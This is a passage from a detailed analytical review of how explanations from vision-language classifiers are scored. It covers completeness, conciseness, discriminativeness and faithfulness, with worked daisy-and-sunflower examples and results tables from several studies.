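| 3 | A few are missing | A few sentences or parts could go |
| 2 | The omissions are major | Several sentences could go |
| 1 | The omissions are severe | Most of the content could go |

Like the Hallucination Free scale, the completeness scale mixes the number of faults with their severity. It is also vague about what counts as a key concept. The paper's appendix first limits the requirement to "relevant" concepts, but then describes an exhaustive account of the scene, including spatial relationships. On the broader reading, an explanation of the daisy photograph should mention the grass behind the flower.

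Suppose the judge takes the narrower view and treats four features of the daisy as key: white petals, a yellow centre, narrow petals and a green stem. The only alternative is the sunflower. One model lists "white petals" and another lists all four features.

| | "White petals" | All four features |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3, or 2 if the judge considers the omissions major | 5 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 5 or lower, depending on how the judge reads the rubric |
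| Is it the smallest sufficient set? | Yes | No |

A model loses two or three points for completeness if it follows the feature-list prompt, but none if it ignores the prompt and writes a longer list. The judge could deduct a point for the longer list under Instruction Following, but that is a separate score, so comparing formats on completeness alone partly rewards ignoring the prompt.

The conciseness score for the longer list is uncertain because the rubric contains two standards. Its general description allows only "strictly necessary information", and the green stem is unnecessary because sunflowers have green stems too. But the description of a 5 requires only that nothing can be removed without losing meaning. Deleting "green stem" would lose true information, so the list could still earn a 5.

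*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which presents another rubric for explanations, gives a more precise definition. It lists three faults: redundant sentences repeat something, irrelevant sentences go beyond the question, and excess sentences give information that a reader does not need to understand the answer. Mentioning the green stem would be excess.

### Complete about what?

The feature-list prompt is about whether the listed features are sufficient for the label, which is a different standard from whether they describe the image completely. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) defines a minimal sufficient reason as the smallest set of input features that keeps the prediction the same when their values stay fixed. For a classifier f and an input v, a set of features S is sufficient if f(x) = f(v) for every input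 x that matches v on all the features in S.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that the whole input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not make an explanation short. The paper distinguishes two ways to require brevity as well. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if nothing can be dropped from it without losing sufficiency, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer members.

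A feature list can be subset-minimal, meaning that no item can be dropped, without being the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a white lily with broad petals joins the daisy and the sunflower as a third option. "White petals" and "narrow petals" together are sufficient to explain the label "daisy", and both are needed because the first rules out only the sunflower and the second only the lily. But "yellow centre" rules out both alternatives on its own. A model that checked only whether it could drop an item from the two-item list would not find this shorter explanation.

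There may also be many minimal sets. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) searched for them in conventional image classifiers, which return a label and no text. They erased concepts from a classifier's internal representation of an image and recorded which small groups of remaining concepts were enough to preserve the label. For pictures that one classifier correctly labelled as cats, one of their search methods found an average of 714 minimal sets per image. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer sets.

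For some pictures of ships, the single concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the label. As an explanation, "harbour" would be sufficient for that classifier, but it would omit the ship and give a person little reason to accept the label, since a harbour can be empty. The feature-list prompt doesn't specify whether the features should be enough for the model or for a reader. If a model writes "white petals", a reader can rule out the sunflower, but the model might not still answer "daisy" if it could see only the petals.

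An explanation can also be complete about the causes of the decision. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) use "completeness" to mean the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system. If a model answered "daisy" partly because of the grass, the list of four flower features would be incomplete in this sense. If it relied only on the white petals, the one-item list would be complete and the other three features would be irrelevant. The judge's scores do not measure this kind of completeness.

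A long explanation can be complete without showing which parts of the input mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines a test in which researchers insert a word into a question. If the word changes the model's answer, the explanation should mention it. A model could pass every time by repeating the entire question, so the paper also measures how often explanations mention inserted words that did not change the answer.

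Researchers asked 41 models for explanations that ranged from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". On measures that correlate a word's effect with its presence in the explanation, one large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored better when it was concise. The researchers think this is mainly because inserted words rarely changed the answer (only 1.4% did on one dataset). When such words are rare, mentioning a harmless word lowers the score more than missing an important one. A test in which more of the words changed the answer could favour longer explanations.

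### Averages with little between them

| Quality | Free text | Feature list | Feature-value pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 |
| Conciseness | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.95 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 |

Omissions were common in all three formats. The averages were about 3.6 to 3.7, so by the calculation used above for false claims, at least a third of the explanations left out something the judge considered important.

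Feature-value pairs lead by 0.08 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the lead may not be due to chance, but it is too small to guide a choice of format. When Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had a different model judge the explanations with the labelled images in view, completeness scores were 0.34 points higher on average, about four times the gap between the formats. The gap would stay the same if scores rose equally for every format, but a modest difference between the rises could erase it.

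Feature lists match free text, which is surprising because only the feature-list prompt specified a minimal set. The models may have listed more than the minimum. The reply template showed two bullet points, which may have encouraged them to give at least two features. The judge may also have been lenient, because its description of the format mentioned a "minimal list". Free text was also limited, since the researchers asked for a concise explanation. The comparison was therefore between two kinds of short explanation, and neither score measures how much the models could have described if asked for everything.

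Conciseness scores are close to the maximum. At least 81% of free-text explanations, 97% of feature lists and 95% of feature-value pairs must have received full marks. The gap between free text and the other two formats is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from a minority of explanations, most of which probably lost a single point. The 0.02 difference between feature lists and feature-value pairs is negligible.

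The conciseness scores do not measure length. A feature-value reply is normally the longest of the three, and its rule check repeats features from its own list. Much of this is redundant by the definition in *Rubrik's Cube*, but the judge hardly penalised it, presumably because the format required the repetition. For someone who has to read hundreds of explanations, word counts are a better guide than these scores.

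The comprehensibility rubric scores explanations from 5 (not complex) to 1 (highly complex). All three formats scored so high that the differences between them matter little in practice. Even with IF-THEN rules, at least 92% of feature-value replies received a 5. The scores are a model's estimate of how easy a non-expert would find each explanation, so they are weaker evidence than a test with readers.

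Work on other kinds of explanation suggests that more complete explanations need not be harder to read. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) tested explanations of automated planning decisions. In one application, giving the language model a graph of the reasons behind a decision raised the average completeness of its explanations from 64% to 84% and made them about 20 words (32%) longer. In a second application, completeness rose from 69% to 85% and a standard readability measure also improved. When there were fewer than five reasons, the language model could give them all without the graph. A model should therefore be able to list all the key features of a flower that has four, although finding features in a photograph is harder than listing reasons from a text.

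Kulesza and colleagues tested whether people benefit from the extra detail. They gave 17 participants up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations that varied in how truthfully and fully they described the recommender. Participants with the most truthful and complete explanations got three of the top four scores for understanding the system, while most of those at the middle level scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people and a middle level to work best. The result is only suggestive, because each group had about four people. These participants were also learning about a system they would use repeatedly, whereas someone checking a single flower label may not need to know about the stem.

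### Opposite effects in different models

The similar averages for completeness hide large differences between the models.

| Model | Free text | Feature list | Feature-value pairs | Change from free text to feature-value pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.76 | 3.94 | 4.24 | +0.48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.48 | 3.71 | 3.92 | +0.44 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.66 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 3.48 | 3.30 | 2.97 | −0.51 |

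Gemini and Gemma gave more complete explanations as feature-value pairs than as free text, while LLaMA gave much less complete ones. All three differences are more than six times their standard errors. Qwen's difference is small enough to be due to chance. The exact tie between free text and feature lists also results from averaging across models, because lists were better for Gemini and Gemma and worse for Qwen and LLaMA.

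The four models were within 0.28 points of one another in free text, but the range was 1.27 points with feature-value pairs. Format matters a good deal for Gemini and LLaMA, in opposite directions, but a user who looked only at the overall averages would conclude that it hardly matters.

The strength of the models only partly explains which ones could use the extra structure. It fits the results for Gemini and LLaMA, which were the most and least accurate when the models gave only a label, at 96.9% and 88.5%. But Qwen and Gemma were practically tied, with 95.1% and 94.4% of the queries classified correctly, and Gemma gained almost as much as Gemini while Qwen gained nothing.

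Size doesn't explain the results any better. LLaMA has by far the most weights of the three downloadable models and lost the most. Gemma uses the fewest weights at a time and was the only one of the three to gain. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family, but faithfulness is a different quality, and the models compared here are mostly from different families. The two models that gained are both from Google, so similarities in training might matter more than strength or size, but four models are too few to tell.

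The Instruction Following scores are a better clue. Gemini's score rose by 0.03 from free text to feature-value pairs, while Gemma's fell by 0.26, Qwen's by 0.40 and LLaMA's by 0.46. The models rank in the same order by change in completeness. Perhaps a model that follows the template easily uses its slots to add detail, while one that has difficulty leaves things out. But two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and the same judge gave both scores in a single reply, so a bad impression on one could have lowered the other.

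The awkward request for features "present only in the Query Image" may also have confused some models. Taken literally, it could exclude most features of a typical daisy. If LLaMA interpreted it this way and Gemini did not, the difference between them would be due to the wording. Rewording the request and running the models again would easily settle the question.

### Concise because there is almost nothing there

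The condition that used the formal language Description Logic took brevity furthest. The prompt specified "minimal and concise" statements and banned ordinary language from the final step. In this notation, a definition of the oxeye daisy might read:

> OxeyeDaisy ≡ hasVisualFeature(WhitePetals) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(YellowCentre)

The symbol ≡ means "is defined as" and ⊓ means "and".

These explanations averaged 4.94 for conciseness, about the same as feature lists, but only 2.31 for completeness. Asking for a minimal reply can't explain the whole drop, because feature lists had the same restriction and averaged 3.62 for completeness.

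| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Comprehensibility | Discriminativeness | Instruction Following | Logical Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.16 | 4.94 | 4.20 | 4.01 | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.96 | 4.86 | 4.30 | 3.99 | 3.17 | 3.20 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 1.06 | 5.00 | 3.39 | 1.69 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 2.05 | 4.94 | 4.00 | 2.69 | 2.91 | 2.72 |

Qwen was the extreme case, with a perfect average for conciseness and almost the lowest possible average for completeness, which means at least 93% of its explanations got the minimum completeness score of 1. Its average for specificity, the share of features that are precise and concrete, was 1.09. The judge found hardly anything in these explanations that described the flower, cat or texture in the picture.

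The template may have contributed. It used placeholders such as "F1" and "F2" where the model was supposed to write features. A model that left them in place might write:

> OxeyeDaisy ≡ hasVisualFeature(F1)

This has the form of a definition but contains no information about daisies. Qwen's scores could come from replies like this or from replies with very vague features.

A strict judge should have given empty definitions a 1 for conciseness, because the rubric describes a 1 as text that a reader could delete without losing any meaning. The judge seems to have rewarded brevity instead. A model can therefore get full marks on this scale by writing almost nothing. This is the opposite of the weakness in the other test, which a model can pass by repeating the whole question.

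Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced the form of Description Logic without including distinguishing visual content. That describes Qwen well and LLaMA to some extent, but not Gemini or Gemma, which both scored about 4 for discriminativeness in this condition. Gemma's score was higher than for its free text. Gemini and Gemma were weaker on form. Both scored only slightly above 3 for Instruction Following, and Gemini's 2.86 for Logical Coherence was its lowest score in any condition, although the notation is meant to make deductions exact.

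The scores for form are uncertain because a language model may misjudge whether a logical statement is valid. The second judge often reached its text limit while reasoning about the notation and returned no score. The researchers suggest using an automatic checker in future work. The checker could test whether a definition is well formed and whether the label follows from it, but it would accept both "F1" and "white petals", so someone would still have to check the content against the image.

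## Whether the explanation separates the chosen class from the others

An explanation can be true, complete and concise but still fit a class that the model rejected. It is more discriminative when a larger share of the features it names distinguish the chosen class from the other candidates.

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) required an explanation to separate the chosen class from the others. In their terms, a description has to fit the image, a definition has to fit the class, and an explanation has to do both. "A large water bird with a white neck and a black back" describes a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross, which lacks the grebe's red eye.

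### Specific features that both classes share

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also scored specificity, the share of the named features that are precise, concrete and non-generic. "Five narrow white petals" is specific because it gives a number, a shape and a colour, but it doesn't separate two wild flowers that both have such petals. A vague feature such as "pale flower" can still rule out a dark red tulip.

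A judge can score specificity from the explanation and the query image alone, but scoring discriminativeness also requires information about what the other candidates look like. Both scales use the same percentage bands as Concept Counting.

The feature that distinguishes the chosen class can depend on which class it is compared with. *Follow-Up Differential Descriptions* (Esfandiarpoor and Bach, 2023) illustrates this with birds. A sparrow's brown colour distinguishes it from a goldfinch, but only its conical bill distinguishes it from a wren, which is also brown.

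"White petals" gets a 5 when the only alternative is a sunflower. It would get a 1 on the unscored global scale, which covers every class in the dataset, because many other flower species also have white petals.

Few short explanations would do well on a global test. Hendricks and colleagues trained a program to identify one of 200 bird species from a written description. It was right for 22% of the descriptions it had not seen before. This is far better than chance (0.5%), but suggests that most of the descriptions did not single out one species. Their writers were recording what they saw, not trying to identify the bird.

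The local score is enough for a user who only has to decide between a daisy and a sunflower. Someone who wants to recognise daisies in a meadow needs features that pass the global test, and none of the three formats required such features.

### How the percentages behave

Suppose a model chooses "daisy" over "sunflower" and its explanation lists white petals, a yellow centre, narrow petals and a green stem. In this example, the sunflower shares the last two features.

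| Features named | Features that separate the daisy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| White petals, yellow centre, narrow petals, green stem | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| White petals, yellow centre | 2 of 2 | 5 |
| White petals | 1 of 1 | 5 |
| White petals, green stem | 1 of 2 | 3 |

Deleting the two shared features raises the score from 3 to 5 without giving the reader any new evidence for the daisy. The one-item list also scores 5, though it contains less evidence than the four-item list, which scores 3. The score therefore measures how free a list is of irrelevant material rather than how much evidence it contains.

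The score also depends on how the judge divides the text into features. The judge might treat "narrow white petals" as one feature that separates the daisy from the other classes and give a 5, or as two features, of which only the colour separates it, and give a 3. Feature-value pairs reduce this ambiguity because the model has already split the petals into colour and shape.

Features that work only in combination are harder to score. When the alternatives are a sunflower and a white lily with broad petals, "white petals" and "narrow petals" identify the daisy only together. The rubric counts features that are "pathognomonic", a medical term for signs that occur in only one disease, so a strict reading would give this adequate explanation a 1. Hendricks and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with birds, so they assessed whole sentences instead of single features. An all-black bird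 with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird, but "black" and "red eye" are much less distinctive separately.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a common method that compares the explanations for different classes on the same input, without counting features. For example, a researcher could ask a model to justify "daisy" and then "sunflower" for the same photograph. The more similar the two explanations are, the less they separate the classes.

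### The lead of feature-value pairs

Feature-value pairs had the highest averages for both qualities.

| Model | Discriminativeness: free text | Feature list | Feature-value pairs | Specificity: free text | Feature list | Feature-value pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.17 | 4.15 | 4.39 | 4.02 | 4.08 | 4.61 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.69 | 3.74 | 4.11 | 3.61 | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 3.75 | 3.42 | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.79 | 4.08 |
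| LLaMA 4 Scout | 3.15 | 3.17 | 3.19 | 3.43 | 3.44 | 3.57 |
| All four | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 |

Feature-value pairs scored higher on discriminativeness than free text (by 0.22 points) and feature lists (by 0.29 points), differences of about four and five times their standard errors. The advantage over free text was largest for Gemma (0.42 points), and there was almost no advantage for LLaMA. The difference between free text and feature lists was small enough that it could be due to chance, and it came entirely from Qwen, whose feature lists scored 0.33 points below its free text.

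The low score for feature lists is surprising, because the percentages favour short lists and the prompt specified the smallest sufficient set. In a choice between two classes, a model that followed this instruction exactly would leave out every feature the classes share and would normally get a 5. With an average of 3.62, at least a third of the lists must have scored below 5. The models apparently often listed features typical of the chosen class instead of those that separate it from the others.

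The most likely reason feature-value pairs led is that the prompt required a rule for every class. A model that has to write one rule for the daisy and another for the sunflower needs conditions that differ, and "stem colour = green" doesn't help because it fits both.

The rules could also have raised the scores without improving the choice of features. If a free-text reply mentions only white petals, the judge has to recall that sunflowers have yellow ones. A feature-value reply usually includes this comparison, so the same feature could score higher.

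The rules explain the specificity result less convincingly, because specificity does not depend on the other classes. Feature-value pairs had a larger lead over free text here, at 0.41 points. The notation itmay be responsible, since it requires a value for a feature such as "petal colour", while free text can mention "distinctive petals" without describing them.

The missing control is free text that must also describe every class, which would help separate these causes. If such text scored about 3.9 for discriminativeness, the requirement to describe the alternatives would be enough to explain the lead. If it stayed near 3.7, the notation would matter more.

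Esfandiarpoor and Bach's results give some reason to expect the first outcome. They used CLIP, an older model that classifies an image by matching it to written descriptions, and had a language model write the descriptions in ordinary language. On the same flower, pet and texture datasets that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used, descriptions contrasting classes that are easily confused gave accuracy 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher than descriptions without such contrasts. So sentences can express useful contrasts when a model is asked for them. But Esfandiarpoor and Bach measured CLIP's accuracy, not how a judge would score the descriptions, and their language model was not given the images.

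### More examples and more candidates

With five labelled examples per class instead of one, discriminativeness rose by an average of 0.26 points across all the explanations, including the axioms. Accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points, while completeness, counting and specificity did not change measurably. This is consistent with the extra photographs helping the models tell typical features from the peculiarities of one plant. Specificity need not improve, because a model can describe either kind of feature precisely.

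Average discriminativeness fell from 3.86 with two candidate classes to 3.40 with four, and no other quality showed a significant trend. Accuracy also fell, from about 97% to 89%. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that extra classes particularly impair the models' ability to find distinguishing features.

Some of the fall in scores from 2-way to 4-way tasks would occur even if the models were just as good at naming distinguishing features. A feature has to separate the daisy from one other flower in a 2-way task, but from three in a 4-way task. If each named feature had an 80% chance of being absent from any one alternative, independently of the others, then on average 80% of the features would separate the chosen class in a 2-way task, 64% in a 3-way task and 51% in a 4-way task. The explanation could be identical in all three cases. A very capable model might compensate by choosing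 rarer features, but a lower score does not show that its reasoning was worse.

### Separating features and correct labels

Explanations with higher discriminativeness scores came with correct labels more often, and the Spearman correlation (ρ) was between 0.30 and 0.35 in the three formats. About 93% of the labels were correct, which limits how high the correlation can go. If no two explanations had the same score and every wrong label came with a lower score than every correct one, ρ would be only about 0.44.

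Completeness and specificity correlated much more weakly with correctness, at roughly 0.13 to 0.18. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues call discriminativeness the strongest predictor of a correct label, although Logical Coherence did slightly better in free text, at 0.36. An earlier study of text tasks, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), found that factually true explanations accompanied correct answers more reliably than explanations that were merely coherent, meaning consistent with the answer.

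The researchers interpret the correlation to mean that a model which finds the separating evidence can both classify the image and explain the result. But the correlation could also arise because each figure combines all four models and all the task sizes. Gemini was the most accurate model and had the highest discriminativeness scores, LLaMA was near the bottom on both measures, and both were higher on 2-way tasks than on 4-way tasks. These differences would produce some correlation even if a given model's scores were unrelated to which of its answers were right.

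The judge may also have noticed wrong labels and given their explanations lower scores. It had the query image and the list of candidates, which in Wang and colleagues' tests were usually enough to classify images from standard datasets. The researchers told the judge to disregard correctness, but such instructions don't always work. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) told language-model judges to ignore length when comparing two answers. All five of the 2026 models they tested still tended to choose the better answer less often when it contained padding.

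However, there is evidence that judges often miss wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 image-reading models judged proposed answers to questions. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when shown the answer alone, but only 29.7% when a plausible explanation was added. The questions were much harder than naming a flower, and the models could correctly answer only about half of them. Even with explanations, the models rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (29.7% against 12.6%), and a judge can create a correlation without catching every wrong label.

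The judge scored all nine qualities in a single reply, which risks a halo effect, where one strong impression affects every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its judges score one criterion at a time for this reason. But if the judge had lowered all its scores for wrong answers, specificity should have fallen about as much as discriminativeness, since the two scales have the same bands. The much weaker correlation for specificity suggests that wrong labels, if they affected the judge's scores at all, mattered mainly where the rubric refers to the chosen class.

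That pattern can arise without a biased judge or any special insight in the model. If a model labels a daisy "sunflower", it can list "white petals", which is accurate but supports "daisy", or "yellow petals", which supports "sunflower" but is false. A judge who correctly follows instructions to look for features that are both visible and distinctive will therefore give most wrong labels a low score, so some of the correlation follows from the definition.

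The effects of extra examples are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation. These examples raised accuracy by 7.0 percentage points and discriminativeness by 0.26 points. If discriminativeness rose only because fewer labels were wrong, explanations of correct labels would have to score about 3.7 points (0.26 ÷ 0.07) higher than explanations of wrong ones. The scale spans only four points, and the correlations imply a gap of very roughly two. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from better explanations of labels whose correctness the extra examples did not change.

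*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) measured separation by removing the names of the possible answers from each explanation and having a language model estimate how strongly the remaining text supported each answer. The model never saw the picture, so wrong labels in the image could not affect its estimates. The score was the chosen answer's share of the total support, from 0 to 1. On average, correct answers scored 0.26 higher than wrong ones on one set of everyday questions about photographs and 0.10 higher on a set of academic questions. The gap disappeared on questions from blind and low-vision people, which the researchers attribute mainly to an answer key that rejected valid answers.

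These results partly support the claim that models are more often correct when their explanations give evidence that separates the chosen class from the others. They do not show that the evidence led to the answers, because the models mostly answered first and explained afterwards. Easy questions could also have made it easier both to answer correctly and to give such evidence.

The flower results show the limits of using discriminativeness to detect labelling errors. The models labelled almost all the flowers correctly, yet their explanations averaged only 3.64 for discriminativeness. At least a third of the explanations therefore scored below the maximum, and nearly all of those accompanied correct labels. A model can label a daisy correctly and then mention its green stem, which other flowers also have.

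Human ratings do not show whether knowing the label affected the scores. In *XplainLLM* (2023), people rated explanations of correct predictions 0.91 out of 1 and explanations of incorrect ones 0.74. The people who checked Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues' judge saw correct labels in green and incorrect ones in red, so the label could have influenced them too.

A stricter test could borrow a method from *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), where people see only the evidence and guess the class. An explanation of a wrong prediction succeeds if people guess the class the model wrongly predicted. For the daisies and sunflowers, researchers would hide the photograph, remove the class names and ask readers to choose between the candidates. With feature-value pairs, researchers would show only the query's features, because the rules could give away the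 answer.

In this test, "yellow petals" would count as evidence separating "sunflower" from the other classes even if the petals were white. The false claim would affect only the score for accuracy to the image. If readers still recovered correct labels more often than wrong ones within the same model and task size, neither a biased judge nor differences between models could explain that result.

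## Whether the explanation reflects how the model decided

Even if readers can recover a model's label from its explanation, the model may have reached that label in another way. An explanation is faithful only if it names what caused the decision, and none of the nine scores in the central experiment measures faithfulness.

### Two models, one explanation

Suppose a prompt contains two labelled photographs, one of an oxeye daisy on a lawn and one of a sunflower against a blue sky. The query is a photograph of another oxeye daisy on a lawn. Model A compares the petals, while model B compares the backgrounds. Both answer "oxeye daisy", and both give the feature list "white petals, yellow centre".

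The judge that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used would receive the same image and reply in both cases, so it could not tell the two models apart. Both features are visible and separate the daisy from the sunflower, so each list deserves a 5 for accuracy to the image and a 5 for discriminativeness, even though only model A's list is faithful.

The other seven scores have the same limit, because each depends only on the text, the image and the requested format. A better rubric would not help, because the judge gets no evidence about the computation that produced the label.

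The label doesn't reveal that model B relies on the background either, since it will be correct as long as the daisies are on lawns. Researchers would have to test the model on a changed picture to find out. If they pasted the daisy onto a blue sky, model A would still output "oxeye daisy", while model B would switch to "sunflower".

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that chain-of-thought text may differ from the computation that produced an answer, but they do not test whether this happened in their experiment.

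Their reply template puts the explanation before the label, but this order doesn't guarantee that the explanation affected the label. Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the label depends on the written text, and explanatorily faithful if the text describes the factors behind the label. To test causal faithfulness, a researcher could change "white petals" to "yellow petals" in a half-finished reply and let the model continue. If it then answered "sunflower", the label would depend on the text. But model B might have written "white petals" only because the lawn had already led it to choose "daisy", and this test would not reveal the lawn's influence.

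### Tests that suit each format

Researchers can test a feature list by removing the named features and seeing whether the label changes. For the daisy, they could paint over the petals and the centre. They can also keep only the named features, by cutting out the flower and placing it on a plain background, and see whether the label stays the same.

Both tests are useful because features can be redundant. Suppose model A uses the petals and the centre, and either would be enough to produce the label. Painting over the petals leaves the label unchanged, which wrongly suggests that the model didn't use them. Keeping only the petals, or removing both features, corrects that impression.

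Feature-value pairs allow a finer test, because researchers can change a value instead of deleting the feature. Under the sunflower rule, a flower with yellow petals and a brown centre is a sunflower, so researchers could give the daisy those colours and check whether the model's answer changes. They could also apply the written rules to new photographs and count how often the result matches the model's label.

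Free text is harder to test because a sentence such as "its overall appearance suggests a daisy" names nothing that researchers can paint over. Researchers therefore often insert a word that changes the model's label and check whether the explanation mentions it. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the model had to decide whether the man was outdoors. At first it gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the text implies he is outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish".

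Free text can also be evaluated with a prediction test, in which an observer reads the explanation and predicts the model's answer to a different input. The test works for any format, so it is the most promising way to compare all three.

The studies below all used text or tables. Their results do not carry over directly to photographs, because removing a feature from a photograph is harder than blanking out a word. For example, a painted-over petal may leave an outline that still identifies the flower.

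### Passing by naming everything

A model can pass a removal test by listing everything in the picture. If it lists the petals, centre, stem, lawn and sky, removing them all leaves nothing to classify, so the label will probably change and the list will pass, even if the model used only the lawn to choose the label.

The inserted-word test has the same weakness if it counts only the insertions that changed the answer, so Siegel and colleagues also count mentions of insertions that left it unchanged.

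Let T be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, F the share of harmless words that they mention, and k the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of harmless ones. The correlation between mattering and being mentioned is

φ = √k (T − F) / √[(Tk + F)((1 − T)k + 1 − F)]

A model that mentions both kinds of word equally often gets no credit, however much it writes.

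The correlation still depends on how often insertions change the answer. In this invented example, the difference between T and F is 40 percentage points for both styles of explanation:

| Explanation | T | F | φ if half the words change the answer | φ if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 10% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Comprehensive | 90% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The two styles tie when inserted words often change the answer, but the concise style scores higher when they change it only 1.4% of the time, the rate Siegel and colleagues found for a large Qwen model on one dataset. Whether short lists or long prose rank higher by φ could therefore depend on which words the researchers insert.

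To avoid this, they propose a second score. They request explanations of five lengths, plot T against F for each, and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect, and it does not depend on k. The two styles in the table would together give 0.78. This score describes what a model can do across a range of lengths, so it is better for comparing models than for comparing formats.

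The insertions were single adjectives and adverbs, and a program searched the explanation for the same word or its stem. The program would miss a synonym and would count "the word 'greyish' is irrelevant" as a mention. The test also misses redundant reasons, because an answer that already has one sufficient reason may not change when a second is added.

### Removing the words that a model names

Doi and colleagues limited the problem of long lists by comparing single-word explanations. They tested two versions of Tulu 2, an older language model, with 7 and 13 billion weights. The models classified short posts by sentiment and news articles by topic, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

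Each model explained its label in three styles. In the attribution style it named the most important word, in the redaction style it rewrote the text with that word blanked out, and in the counterfactual style it changed one word to change the label. The researchers then gave the edited text to the same model in a new session and counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed.

The table gives the percentage of faithful explanations from the 13-billion model, before and after the researchers trained it to explain itself better.

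| Style | Sentiment | Whether one sentence follows | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redaction | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The scores before training look very poor partly because removing a single word often leaves the label unchanged, even if it is the most influential word. If a post says "boring and awful", for example, removing either word may not change the label. To create the training data, the researchers blanked out every word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's label. On 1,000 sentiment examples, removing that word changed the 13-billion-parameter model's label only 30% of the time, compared with 13% for the word the model had named. The words the model named were a little under half as effective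 as the best available ones.

Training on these influential words raised the scores in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training on correct labels instead raised them little or not at all, so the benefit came from the explanations. Training in one style also raised the scores for the other styles, which suggests that the models learned something about which words affected their answers and not just how to fill in a template.

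The ranking of the styles varies. Before training, the counterfactual style was the best of the three for sentiment and the worst for news topics. Unlike the other two, it has the model add a word that can push the label the other way. Replacing "hate" with "love" is a stronger intervention than blanking out "hate", so a higher score for this style does not necessarily mean that its explanations better reflect how the model decided.

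When the models could name any number of words, the attribution score for sentiment before training rose from 12.0% to 21.6% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 23.4% for the larger one. Some of this increase may reflect better explanations, but blanking out more words also makes the label more likely to change.

Brandl and Eberle (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached a more favourable result. They had four open models pick out the words in film reviews and news articles that supported a correct answer. They then masked those words step by step and tracked the probability of the correct answer relative to the alternative. The models' choices were at least as faithful as those of human annotators, especially over roughly the first 10% of the text masked.

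But this result depends on the order in which the researchers masked the words. The models had not ranked the words they selected, and the researchers masked those with the largest measured effect first. When they masked the same words in random order, the drop was less pronounced. The experiment therefore shows that the selections contained influential words, but not that the models knew which of them mattered most.

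### Fields, values and outside methods

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to feature-value pairs. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, and each record consists of named fields with values, such as "Model: Nikon D850". The study tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model gave an answer, a score for the importance of every field or word, and an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer.

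The researchers removed the highest-scored features in steps, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measured how well the model classified the records after each step. They plotted this performance against the share removed and calculated the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because removing features that really matter should make performance drop sharply early on. A model can't improve its score by naming more features, since the researchers removed the same share of features for every explanation.

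The areas for the models' own explanations ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 for fields and from 0.13 to 0.31 for words. Post-hoc methods, which estimate importance from outside the model by altering the input many times, stayed below 0.1. The pattern was similar for the edited records. The models' own field-level edits reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for edits from the post-hoc methods.

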